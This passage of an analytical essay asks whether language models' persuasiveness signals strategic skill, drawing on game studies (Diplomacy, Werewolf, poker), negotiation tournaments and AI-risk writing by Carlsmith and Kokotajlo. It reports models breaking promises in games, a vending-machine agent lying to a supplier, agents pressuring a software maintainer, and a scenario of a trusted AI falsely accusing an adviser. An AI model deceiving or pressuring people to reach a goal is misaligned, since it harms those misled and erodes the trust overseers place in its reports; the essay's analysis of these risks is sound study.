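Models also broke many of their promises, with average betrayal rates over eight games per model ranging from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2. The four models that Duffy and colleagues tracked broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's units, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. The researchers see signs that the models understood which promises would disadvantage them most. A simpler explanation is that a player can stay neutral by doing nothing, but must give a correct order at the right moment to support another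 player. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, and the researchers counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some betrayals may have been mistakes.

### Hidden-role games

In Werewolf, also known as Mafia, a few players are secretly werewolves, who kill someone each night. During the day, everyone argues about who the werewolves are and votes to expel one player. The werewolves have to talk others out of suspecting them, and the remaining players, the villagers, have to convince each other of the truth.

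*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested largely the same models at Werewolf, chess and two-player poker. Its version of Werewolf has eight players: two werewolves, four villagers, a doctor who can protect someone each night and a seer who can learn one player's role each night. The researchers ran about 31,500 games and estimated how much each model contributed in each role. The table ranks the eight models that played all three games.

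| Model | Werewolf | Chess | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Grok 4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Across the eight models, the rank correlation is 0.62 between Werewolf and chess, 0.21 between Werewolf and poker, and 0.02 between chess and poker. With so few models, a correlation has to be about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so these data are consistent with either a moderate link or no link. But they make it doubtful that "strategic skill" is a single quantity, since Gemini 3 Pro led at chess and lost money at poker.

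A Werewolf rating, too, measures more than persuasion, because a player can also win by working out who is lying. The results for the seer are a closer measure of persuasion, because a seer who has found a werewolf must convince the others without becoming the next victim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast hurt their team in this role. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that these models had trouble sharing what they knew without looking suspicious.

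Some researchers measure persuasion within the game. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) compares what observing models believe about the accuser and the accused before and after each accusation, so an accusation can count as persuasive even if the accuser's team loses. *Beyond Survival* (2025) scores speech and decisions separately, using the winning side's strategy in human games as the right answer. About half of the models' results were below 0.50. The speech test is multiple choice, so it measures whether a model picks a sensible position, not whether anyone would believe it.

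A tendency to persuade doesn't seem to help models much in Werewolf, a game with hidden roles. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a questionnaire to place models on a scale from accommodating to persuasive, then had them play the game. The more persuasive models won 40% to 51% of their games, and the more accommodating ones won 54% to 57%. The accommodating models also identified other players' roles more accurately, so they may have won more often by listening to other players. But each model played only 72 games, so the win rates have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The questionnaire also measured how inclined the models were to persuade, rather than how well they could do it.

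Training a model to persuade can help it win. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) adds a module that refines a player's messages according to how they are likely to change the listeners' responses. Sixteen volunteers each played five games of Werewolf with six AI players. The agent with the module won more often than the other agents and the humans, and it received the fewest votes from the humans. According to *Beyond What to Say* (2026), several earlier Werewolf systems instead added components to make up for language models' limited strategic decision-making. Since developers can add a component for either planning or persuasion, the two abilities need not improve together.

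### Negotiation tournaments

In a negotiation, the persuader wants a good price as well as agreement. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a large competition in which people submitted written instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other. The researchers used GPT-4.5 to score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for its emphasis on warmth and, separately, on dominance. Warmth was crucial to success. Dominance helped agents get more out of the deals they made but had no significant effect on other outcomes.

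A seller can do better on one of these outcomes and worse on another. For example, a pushy seller who closes five deals out of ten at a profit of £32 each makes £160, while a friendly one who closes nine at a profit of £20 each makes £180. Neither the number of deals nor the profit measures persuasion directly, because nobody recorded what the buyers were willing to pay before the conversation. The competitors also wrote the instructions that were rated for warmth and dominance, so much of the strategy may have come from them rather than from the models.

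### Why wins are hard to interpret

A game's result depends on persuasion, tactics, luck and the quality of the opponents, and new instructions alone can change it. When Duffy and colleagues told Devstral Small to play more aggressively, with instructions such as "Your units are conquistadors, not castle guards", it won nine games out of ten instead of three. Nobody had retrained the model, and the new instructions were about moving units, so its skill at persuasion probably hadn't improved as much as its win rate.

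Win rates also depend on the rules. In Game Arena's Werewolf trials with Gemini 3 Pro playing every role, the villagers won 73% of games under the standard rules and 57% after the researchers changed the rules to make the game fairer. A model that was often assigned to the villagers' side under the standard rules would have looked more skilful than it was.

A model can also do well by beating weak opponents heavily. Grok 4 came third at poker overall but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It made up for this with large wins in some matches, including 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the worst player. A persuader could similarly look strong because a few opponents are very easily persuaded. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) points out that when all the players are models, their ratings are relative to each other and can't show how they compare with people.

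Better evidence would come from changing one part of the system at a time. Researchers could keep Cicero's planning engine and replace its language model with a newer one, or keep the language model and weaken the engine. If better messages won more games with the same engine, the gain would come from communication. If the same language model were more persuasive with the stronger engine, planning would be helping persuasion, perhaps by finding proposals that the other player has good reason to accept.

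### Persuasion as a step in a longer task

Persuasion experiments usually give the persuader a target and a goal. In a longer task, an agent has to decide whether to persuade anyone and, if so, whom, of what and when, and these choices can matter more than the message.

An agent might need two votes on a committee of three, where everyone is currently opposed. It has time for one conversation, and it has a 40% chance of changing the mind of whichever member it talks to. One member, Ben, always votes the way another member, Ann, does. Talking to Ann therefore gives the agent a 40% chance of winning the vote, while talking to Ben or the third member, Carla, gives it none. An experiment that assigned the agent one of the three at random would measure the 40% but not whether the agent would choose to talk to Ann, which the result depends on.

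In Cicero, the engine chose what to ask for, and other modules decided when to speak and to whom. A general language model has to make these choices itself. In the Turkey test, for example, the models could message some or all of the other players and use a different approach with each. But the score measured only how relationships changed, so a model that picked the right player to approach would score no higher than one that messaged everyone and got the same result.

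The choice of target matters more in a network, because targets talk to each other. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) placed persuaders in simulated social networks, using four language models, five networks and 55 policy statements. Direct contact with a persuader predicted changes of opinion in the next round, and agents not instructed to persuade passed on some of the influence, so a persuader can gain by reaching someone with many contacts. The agents also planned strategies before writing their messages but followed those plans only partly, so a sensible written plan is weak evidence that a model will act on it.

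The best time to make an offer depends on the other side's interests. In *Age of LLM* (2026), two models fight a war with limited information about each other and can send messages. They accepted only 1 of 14 peace offers, 3 of 46 ceasefires and 3 of 59 ultimatums. Weak persuasion may not be the reason, because an accepted peace gives each side one point and a win gives three. If a loss is worth nothing, a player who sees more than a one-in-three chance of winning should refuse peace. A message can change that decision only by changing the player's estimate of its chances. A good strategist would therefore offer peace once the other side's prospects had worsened, when a plain message might be enough.

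Agents already try to influence people and other agents during longer tasks. The vending-machine agent that lied to a supplier about a rival's price chose when to lie and to whom. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had pressed the maintainer of a real piece of software, who refused. In such a case, the agent has to treat a person's agreement as a step towards its goal, which is a strategic choice even if the message is ordinary. The maintainer's refusal doesn't show that the agents lacked a plan.

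The attempt alone doesn't prove much planning either, since an agent may have learned from its training text that people who are stuck ask whoever is in charge. To test for planning, researchers could change who has the power to approve a request, or make asking counterproductive, and see whether the agent changes its target or keeps quiet. They could also have one model choose the target and timing while another writes the message, then swap the roles. If the same models did best in both roles, that would be direct evidence that models with more strategic skill are also more persuasive.

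## The argument from persuasion to strategy

Anyone who takes a model's persuasiveness as a sign of strategic skill needs an argument that leads from one to the other. A natural one has four premises:

1. Persuading many different people requires predicting how they will respond.
2. The best explanation of good predictions is a causal model of people's minds.
3. A system that has such a model can plan with it.
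4. Planning for one listener extends to planning for many actors and distant consequences.

Small doubts about each premise add up. If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8^4, or about 41%. If any premise is false, a persuasive model might still be a good strategist, but this argument would give no reason to think so.

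### Predicting how people will respond

Leading models have changed people's minds about hundreds of political positions, often while answering objections that came up only during the conversation. A system that chose its replies without regard to their effect would be unlikely to do this. So the models must contain some information about which replies work, and using that information to choose a reply is a kind of prediction.

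However, the information may only be about people in general. Suppose half the voters in a town are parents and half are pensioners, and a persuader wants them to support a new swimming pool. An argument about health raises support by 9 points among parents and 7 among pensioners, while an argument about loneliness raises it by 6 points among parents and 8 among pensioners. Using the health argument on everybody raises support by 8 points on average, and choosing the better argument for each listener raises it by 8.5. A persuader that knows nothing about the individual listener can therefore get 94% of the best possible result.

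Personal information gave a small benefit in the political experiments, which suggests that real audiences are often like this. Packing many claims into a message further reduces the need for prediction.

A defender of the premise can answer that someone still had to discover that the health argument works. For a language model, training may have done this, and the reward model in the political experiments did predict changes of opinion. But this answer supports only a weaker premise, that persuasion requires words suited to how people usually respond. The rest of the argument depends on the persuader predicting the particular person it is talking to, which is more demanding. The original premise is more plausible when listeners differ greatly from each other or have good reasons to refuse.

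### From prediction to a causal model

If a persuader predicts new people well, a causal model of their beliefs and desires seems a better explanation than a huge stock of learned responses, because there are too many kinds of listener to learn a separate response for each. In a game like MindGames, if a target could know or not know each of nine facts, and could like, dislike or not care about each of three attributes, there would be 2^9 × 3^3 = 13,824 possible targets. The single rule that people choose whatever looks best, given what they know and value, covers all of them. Real listeners vary far more than this. Moore and colleagues also think it plausible that good persuasion requires such a causal model, which lets a persuader predict how a particular message would affect the target.

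But a single association can apply to many people. A bookseller can learn that customers who ask about gardens often like books about birds, and use this with new customers without knowing why it is true. Moore and colleagues explain o3's results in a similar way. The model could match facts to a target's values when it had access to those values, but when it didn't, it revealed facts anyway. They suggest that its training may have rewarded long, informative answers, or that it recalled arguments that usually go with the topic.

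But o3 may also have failed for other reasons, such as losing track of information. This weakens the objection, though it also means that behaviour in a single setting can't establish that a causal model is present.

A persuader that relies on associations from earlier petitions should behave differently from one with a causal model when the situation changes. Suppose the council announces that everyone who signs the petition for the pool will pay an extra £50 in tax. The first persuader would go on talking about health. The second would expect people to worry about the £50 and deal with that first. In practice, it is hard to find a change unlike anything in a model's training text, since plenty of text is about people who don't want to pay for things.

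GPT-5 succeeded at giving characters false beliefs about other characters' beliefs, which suggests that some models might pass such a test, but that task involved no persuasive conversation. The usual persuasion experiments don't change the situation in this way, so a high score in them gives the second premise little support.

### From a model to a plan

A causal model predicts what would happen if a system sent a given message. To plan, the system can compare the predictions for several possible messages, pick the one with the best predicted result, and do the same for the next message. Cicero's engine did roughly this with military orders. If a system can already make these predictions, the remaining step to planning looks small.

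In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) gives a reason to treat planning as a separate step in the argument. He defines agentic planning as making and carrying out plans to pursue objectives, based on models of the world. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request may not be doing this, because it doesn't use the plan to choose its own actions. Carlsmith also lists tasks that didn't seem to require agentic planning at the levels of performance he knew, including predicting human responses, translating languages and classifying proteins.

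Experiments support the separation, since several models that were good at answering questions about characters' beliefs were much worse at creating those beliefs. Planning a conversation also requires knowing which possible exchanges to ignore, which is a separate skill from answering each question well. If a persuader considers ten possible messages at each turn, and the listener might give any of five replies to each, one exchange can go 50 ways and four exchanges can go 50^4, or 6.25 million, ways. A planner has to ignore nearly all of these.

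The defender can reasonably reply that developers can add the missing part. Some systems already combine a language model with a program that searches through possible continuations. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that automates its chief executive's planning by combining four systems, none of which has to plan on its own. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks them into tasks.

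So the third premise is fairly plausible if it is about what developers could build around a model that understands people, but less plausible if it is about the model alone, which is what most persuasion experiments test.

### From one listener to the wider world

What happens after a conversation depends largely on other people. The listener may tell a friend, a competitor may cut its prices, or a regulator may open an inquiry. A system that can predict what Ann will do when it gives her an argument should also be able to predict what Ben will do when Ann repeats it to him, because a causal model of minds does not seem to be limited to one person or to the next ten minutes.

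In practice, errors accumulate. If a system predicts each response correctly 90% of the time, it will predict ten in a row correctly only about 35% of the time (0.9^10), so a plan that depends on all ten will usually fail. During a conversation, the persuader can correct itself after every reply, but afterwards it may get no feedback until much later, such as when a customer asks for a refund. The number of relationships to track also grows faster than the number of people. *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so three people form 3 pairs and the seven players in a game of Diplomacy form 21.

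Many distant consequences also depend on stock, prices or delivery times, which a model of minds does little to predict. Barnes gives another reason to expect a gap between persuasion and strategy: short conversations provide training data much faster than long projects do. The results fit this expectation. Cicero won at Diplomacy without planning for how its messages would affect later turns, and language models that persuade well have earned far less in a simulated year of business than a good human strategy might.

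A defender of the argument might blame such failures on memory rather than foresight. An agent that writes a staff policy and then loses track of it may have reasoned well when it wrote the policy, and better record-keeping might fix the problem. Newer models have also improved quickly at the business simulation. But if long-range success depends on memory, record-keeping and training on long tasks, a tester should examine those. A persuasion score measures none of them, so this last premise is the hardest to support with evidence from persuasion.

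### Performance and competence

Both sides of this dispute infer a hidden ability from visible behaviour. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology that helps to assess such inferences. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when it has to show that knowledge. For example, babies apparently know that things fall. They stare for longer, as if surprised, when psychologists show them a puppet show in which an object floats without support. They still drop their favourite toys, which can look like ignorance of gravity, but they do so because they can't yet control their hands well.

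A model that fails a test of strategy may similarly have an ability that the test didn't bring out. o1-preview usually lost the hidden version of MindGames but won most of its games once the format made it choose between asking and telling. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Hu and Frank, who showed that incidental demands of a task can mask a model's abilities. This helps the defender of the four premises, because some apparent gaps between persuasion and planning may be gaps in performance rather than ability.

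The distinction between competence and performance also counts against those who defend the argument. Firestone points out that people and machines can perform equally well for different reasons. A canvasser might raise £5 by noticing that a listener has grandchildren, and a model might raise £5 by listing a dozen facts about malnutrition. The equal sums wouldn't show that both understood the listener equally well. Someone who denies that a model's planning failures show a lack of competence should be just as careful about inferring competence from its success at persuasion.

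Firestone proposes making the comparison fairer by putting human limits on the machine, putting the machine's limits on people, or adapting the task to each. The experiment that slowed AI persuaders to human typing speed took the first approach, and it removed the AI's lead over coached debaters. A fair test of planning might instead give the model notes of what the target had said and a reminder that it could ask questions.

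Sometimes the difference remains after researchers remove a possible obstacle. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never its grammar. After that, it was safer to conclude that the ability itself was missing. If a current model kept failing the hidden games despite notes and reminders, it would be reasonable to conclude that it lacks the ability to plan with theory of mind.

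### Managing others and general intelligence

The evolution of human intelligence might offer separate support for a link between persuasion and strategic reasoning. According to the social intelligence hypothesis, which the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey put forward in 1976, primates became intelligent largely because they had to deal with each other. An ape did better if it could tell who was angry, who owed it a favour and who might join an alliance. The abilities that developed this way were then useful for other things. If managing others drove the growth of general intelligence in our ancestors, skill at influencing people might look like a sign of general intelligence in a machine too.

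Biologists still disagree about the hypothesis, and some think finding food mattered more. Even if it is right, a link that evolution produced need not hold in a trained model. Carlsmith notes that very different pressures shape AI systems, and thinks claims of the form "humans do this task using that ability, so AI will need it too" have a poor track record. He also mentions squirrels, which seem to plan ahead when they bury nuts for the winter but may do much less planning than a person would for the same purpose.

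The social life described by the hypothesis also differs greatly from a persuasion experiment. Apes live with the same companions for years, so a trick that works today can lead to a fight next month. A model in an experiment talks to a stranger for ten minutes and never interacts with them again. If the hypothesis shows that any social skill is a sign of general intelligence, it is the skill of managing long relationships, which a one-off change on an opinion scale doesn't measure.

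### The common factor across benchmarks

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability explains this. Researchers have since found a similar pattern in language models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of abilities such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

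Models' scores on different tasks are strongly correlated, though studies differ on how far a single factor explains this. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks, but identified three separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks to one factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the figure at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.

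If almost every ability rises with a common factor, persuasion and planning may well do so too. This would support the claim that they rise together without relying on any of the four premises. But these studies seem not to have tested persuasion. None of the benchmarks that Krakauer names tests it, and the others appear to rely on similar standard tests. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence, partly because they would expect a truly general ability to show up in spatial tests as well as verbal ones. The same caution applies to assuming that the common factor extends to persuasion.

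Other evidence doesn't settle whether persuasion belongs with other strategic abilities. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* concludes that persuasion depends on the structure of the interaction as well as the quality of the model. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) says that some link with general capability is to be expected, but that its exact nature is unclear. It also cites a study that ranked six models by how often they manipulated in each of six settings. The rankings in different settings were almost unrelated (an average correlation of 0.055), but the study measured willingness to manipulate rather than skill at it.

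Even a clear link with the common factor would leave the relation between persuasion and planning open. Let *a* be the correlation of persuasion with the factor, and *b* the correlation of planning with it. The correlation between persuasion and planning must then lie in the range

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.8, that range runs from −0.12 to 0.92. If persuasion and planning share only the factor, their correlation is exactly *ab*, or 0.4, and a persuasion score would not help predict planning for someone who already knew the factor score.

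There is also some doubt about what the general factor is. Krakauer distinguishes a statistical pattern from a single ability that causes it. In a primary school, taller children tend to spell better because they are usually older. Newer models are likewise better than older ones at almost everything, which raises the correlation between any two benchmarks. Model size explains only part of the pattern. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews one analysis in which size accounted for only 25% of the variation in the general factor.

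The factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer found that, on a set of four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. These figures come from only eight and four models respectively, so the drop could be due to chance. If the drop is real, abilities are becoming less correlated as developers train models for particular kinds of work, and scores on one ability will become less useful for predicting another.

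### Persuasion without agency

Some writers on AI risk keep persuasion and strategy apart from the start. Carlsmith describes the systems that worry him most as having three properties:

- They have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. His examples include scientific research, hacking, political strategy, and persuasion and manipulation.
- They engage in agentic planning.
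- They have strategic awareness, meaning that their plans draw on a reasonably accurate picture of what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the world.

On these definitions, a system could be more persuasive than any human and have only the first property. A system can also plan without strategic awareness. Carlsmith's example is AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go but models nothing beyond the board. Strategic awareness, as he defines it, is about power in particular, so it is narrower than strategic reasoning as a whole, and a model that foresaw every refund might still lack it.

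Carlsmith doesn't expect the properties to remain separate. He thinks planning and strategic awareness are so useful that developers will have strong incentives to build systems with both, and that the two might also appear as by-products of training for something else. This gives some reason to expect future persuasive models to be strategic as well, but it would apply equally to models that are good at mathematics, because it depends on developers wanting systems that can plan.

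Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, argues that persuasive AI could matter a great deal without being able to plan. He wrote before today's chatbots existed and counted other kinds of software as persuasion tools, such as programs that choose what news people see and coaches that suggest what to say in a conversation. He expected gradual progress and improving defences, but thought even a modest shift could damage public debate. For example, he considered it a big deal if a tool helps a group's ideas spread at a 10% higher rate. If that advantage applies in every round of spreading, the ideas will reach about 2.6 times as many people after ten rounds as they would otherwise (1.1^10).

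In this picture, people supply the strategy. A political movement decides whom to approach and what it wants from them, and the software makes each approach more successful. People may also use the tools on themselves and become more committed to what they already believe. The software doesn't need a goal of its own or the ability to predict what will happen next year.

The full title of Kokotajlo's post ends with "AI takeover without AGI or agency?", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. When a reader asked why he called these effects a takeover, he replied that this part of the title had been a mistake. He went on to describe a group that uses AI tools to entrench its ideology and take over the world, and said that this could count as an AI takeover even though the AIs weren't agents. He withdrew the wording without concluding that persuasion requires agency, and his reasons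 for thinking that persuasion tools matter don't depend on the wording.

### Trust in capable systems

The link between persuasion and strategy could also run the other way, with general competence making a model more persuasive. A forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, argues that people will believe very capable AIs because doing so has served them well. In its main example, a politician ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state later spends $40 million on emergency repairs. The politician learns to listen to the AI, and when it later falsely claims that a longtime adviser is disloyal, the politician has no particular reason to doubt this claim more than the earlier ones that proved true.

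Bayes' theorem shows how much a track record can do here. Suppose the politician thinks there is a 5% chance that the adviser is disloyal, and that the AI gets such questions right with probability *a*, whatever the truth is. After the accusation, the politician should put the chance of disloyalty at

0.05*a* / (0.05*a* + 0.95(1 − *a*))

An AI asserts a claim that a listener had given a 5% chance of being true. The listener should now give it a chance of about 17% if the AI is right 80% of the time, 50% if it is right 95% of the time, and 84% if it is right 99% of the time. The AI could use exactly the same words in all three cases. Its earlier accuracy makes the difference, and that accuracy adds as much credibility to a lie as to a true statement.

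A commenter on the post objected that this is deference to competence rather than persuasion. He compared such AIs to human technical advisers, who are often biased and influential but whom he wouldn't call extremely persuasive. He expected AI to cause much greater problems only if decision-makers could no longer follow the issues and had to defer on almost everything. The post's author replied that the AI might not need to be very persuasive, since much of its influence would come from trust and from control over the information people see. The two largely agree and differ mainly on whether to call this influence persuasion.

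The definition of persuasion affects what one can infer from it. If persuasion means any change of mind that a conversation causes, deference counts, and more capable systems will become more persuasive as people come to rely on them. Strategic skill would be one source of that reliance, so the two could rise together. But this gives no reason to infer strategic skill from the persuasion experiments so far. In most of them, people talked briefly to a system they had no history with, often without knowing whether it was a person or a machine, so its persuasiveness didn't come from a record of giving them good advice.

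An experiment could measure the effect of trust separately. Researchers could give people an assistant for a month, make it more accurate for some of them than for others, and then have it send everyone the same persuasive message. Any difference between the groups in how far people changed their minds would come from the assistant's earlier accuracy.
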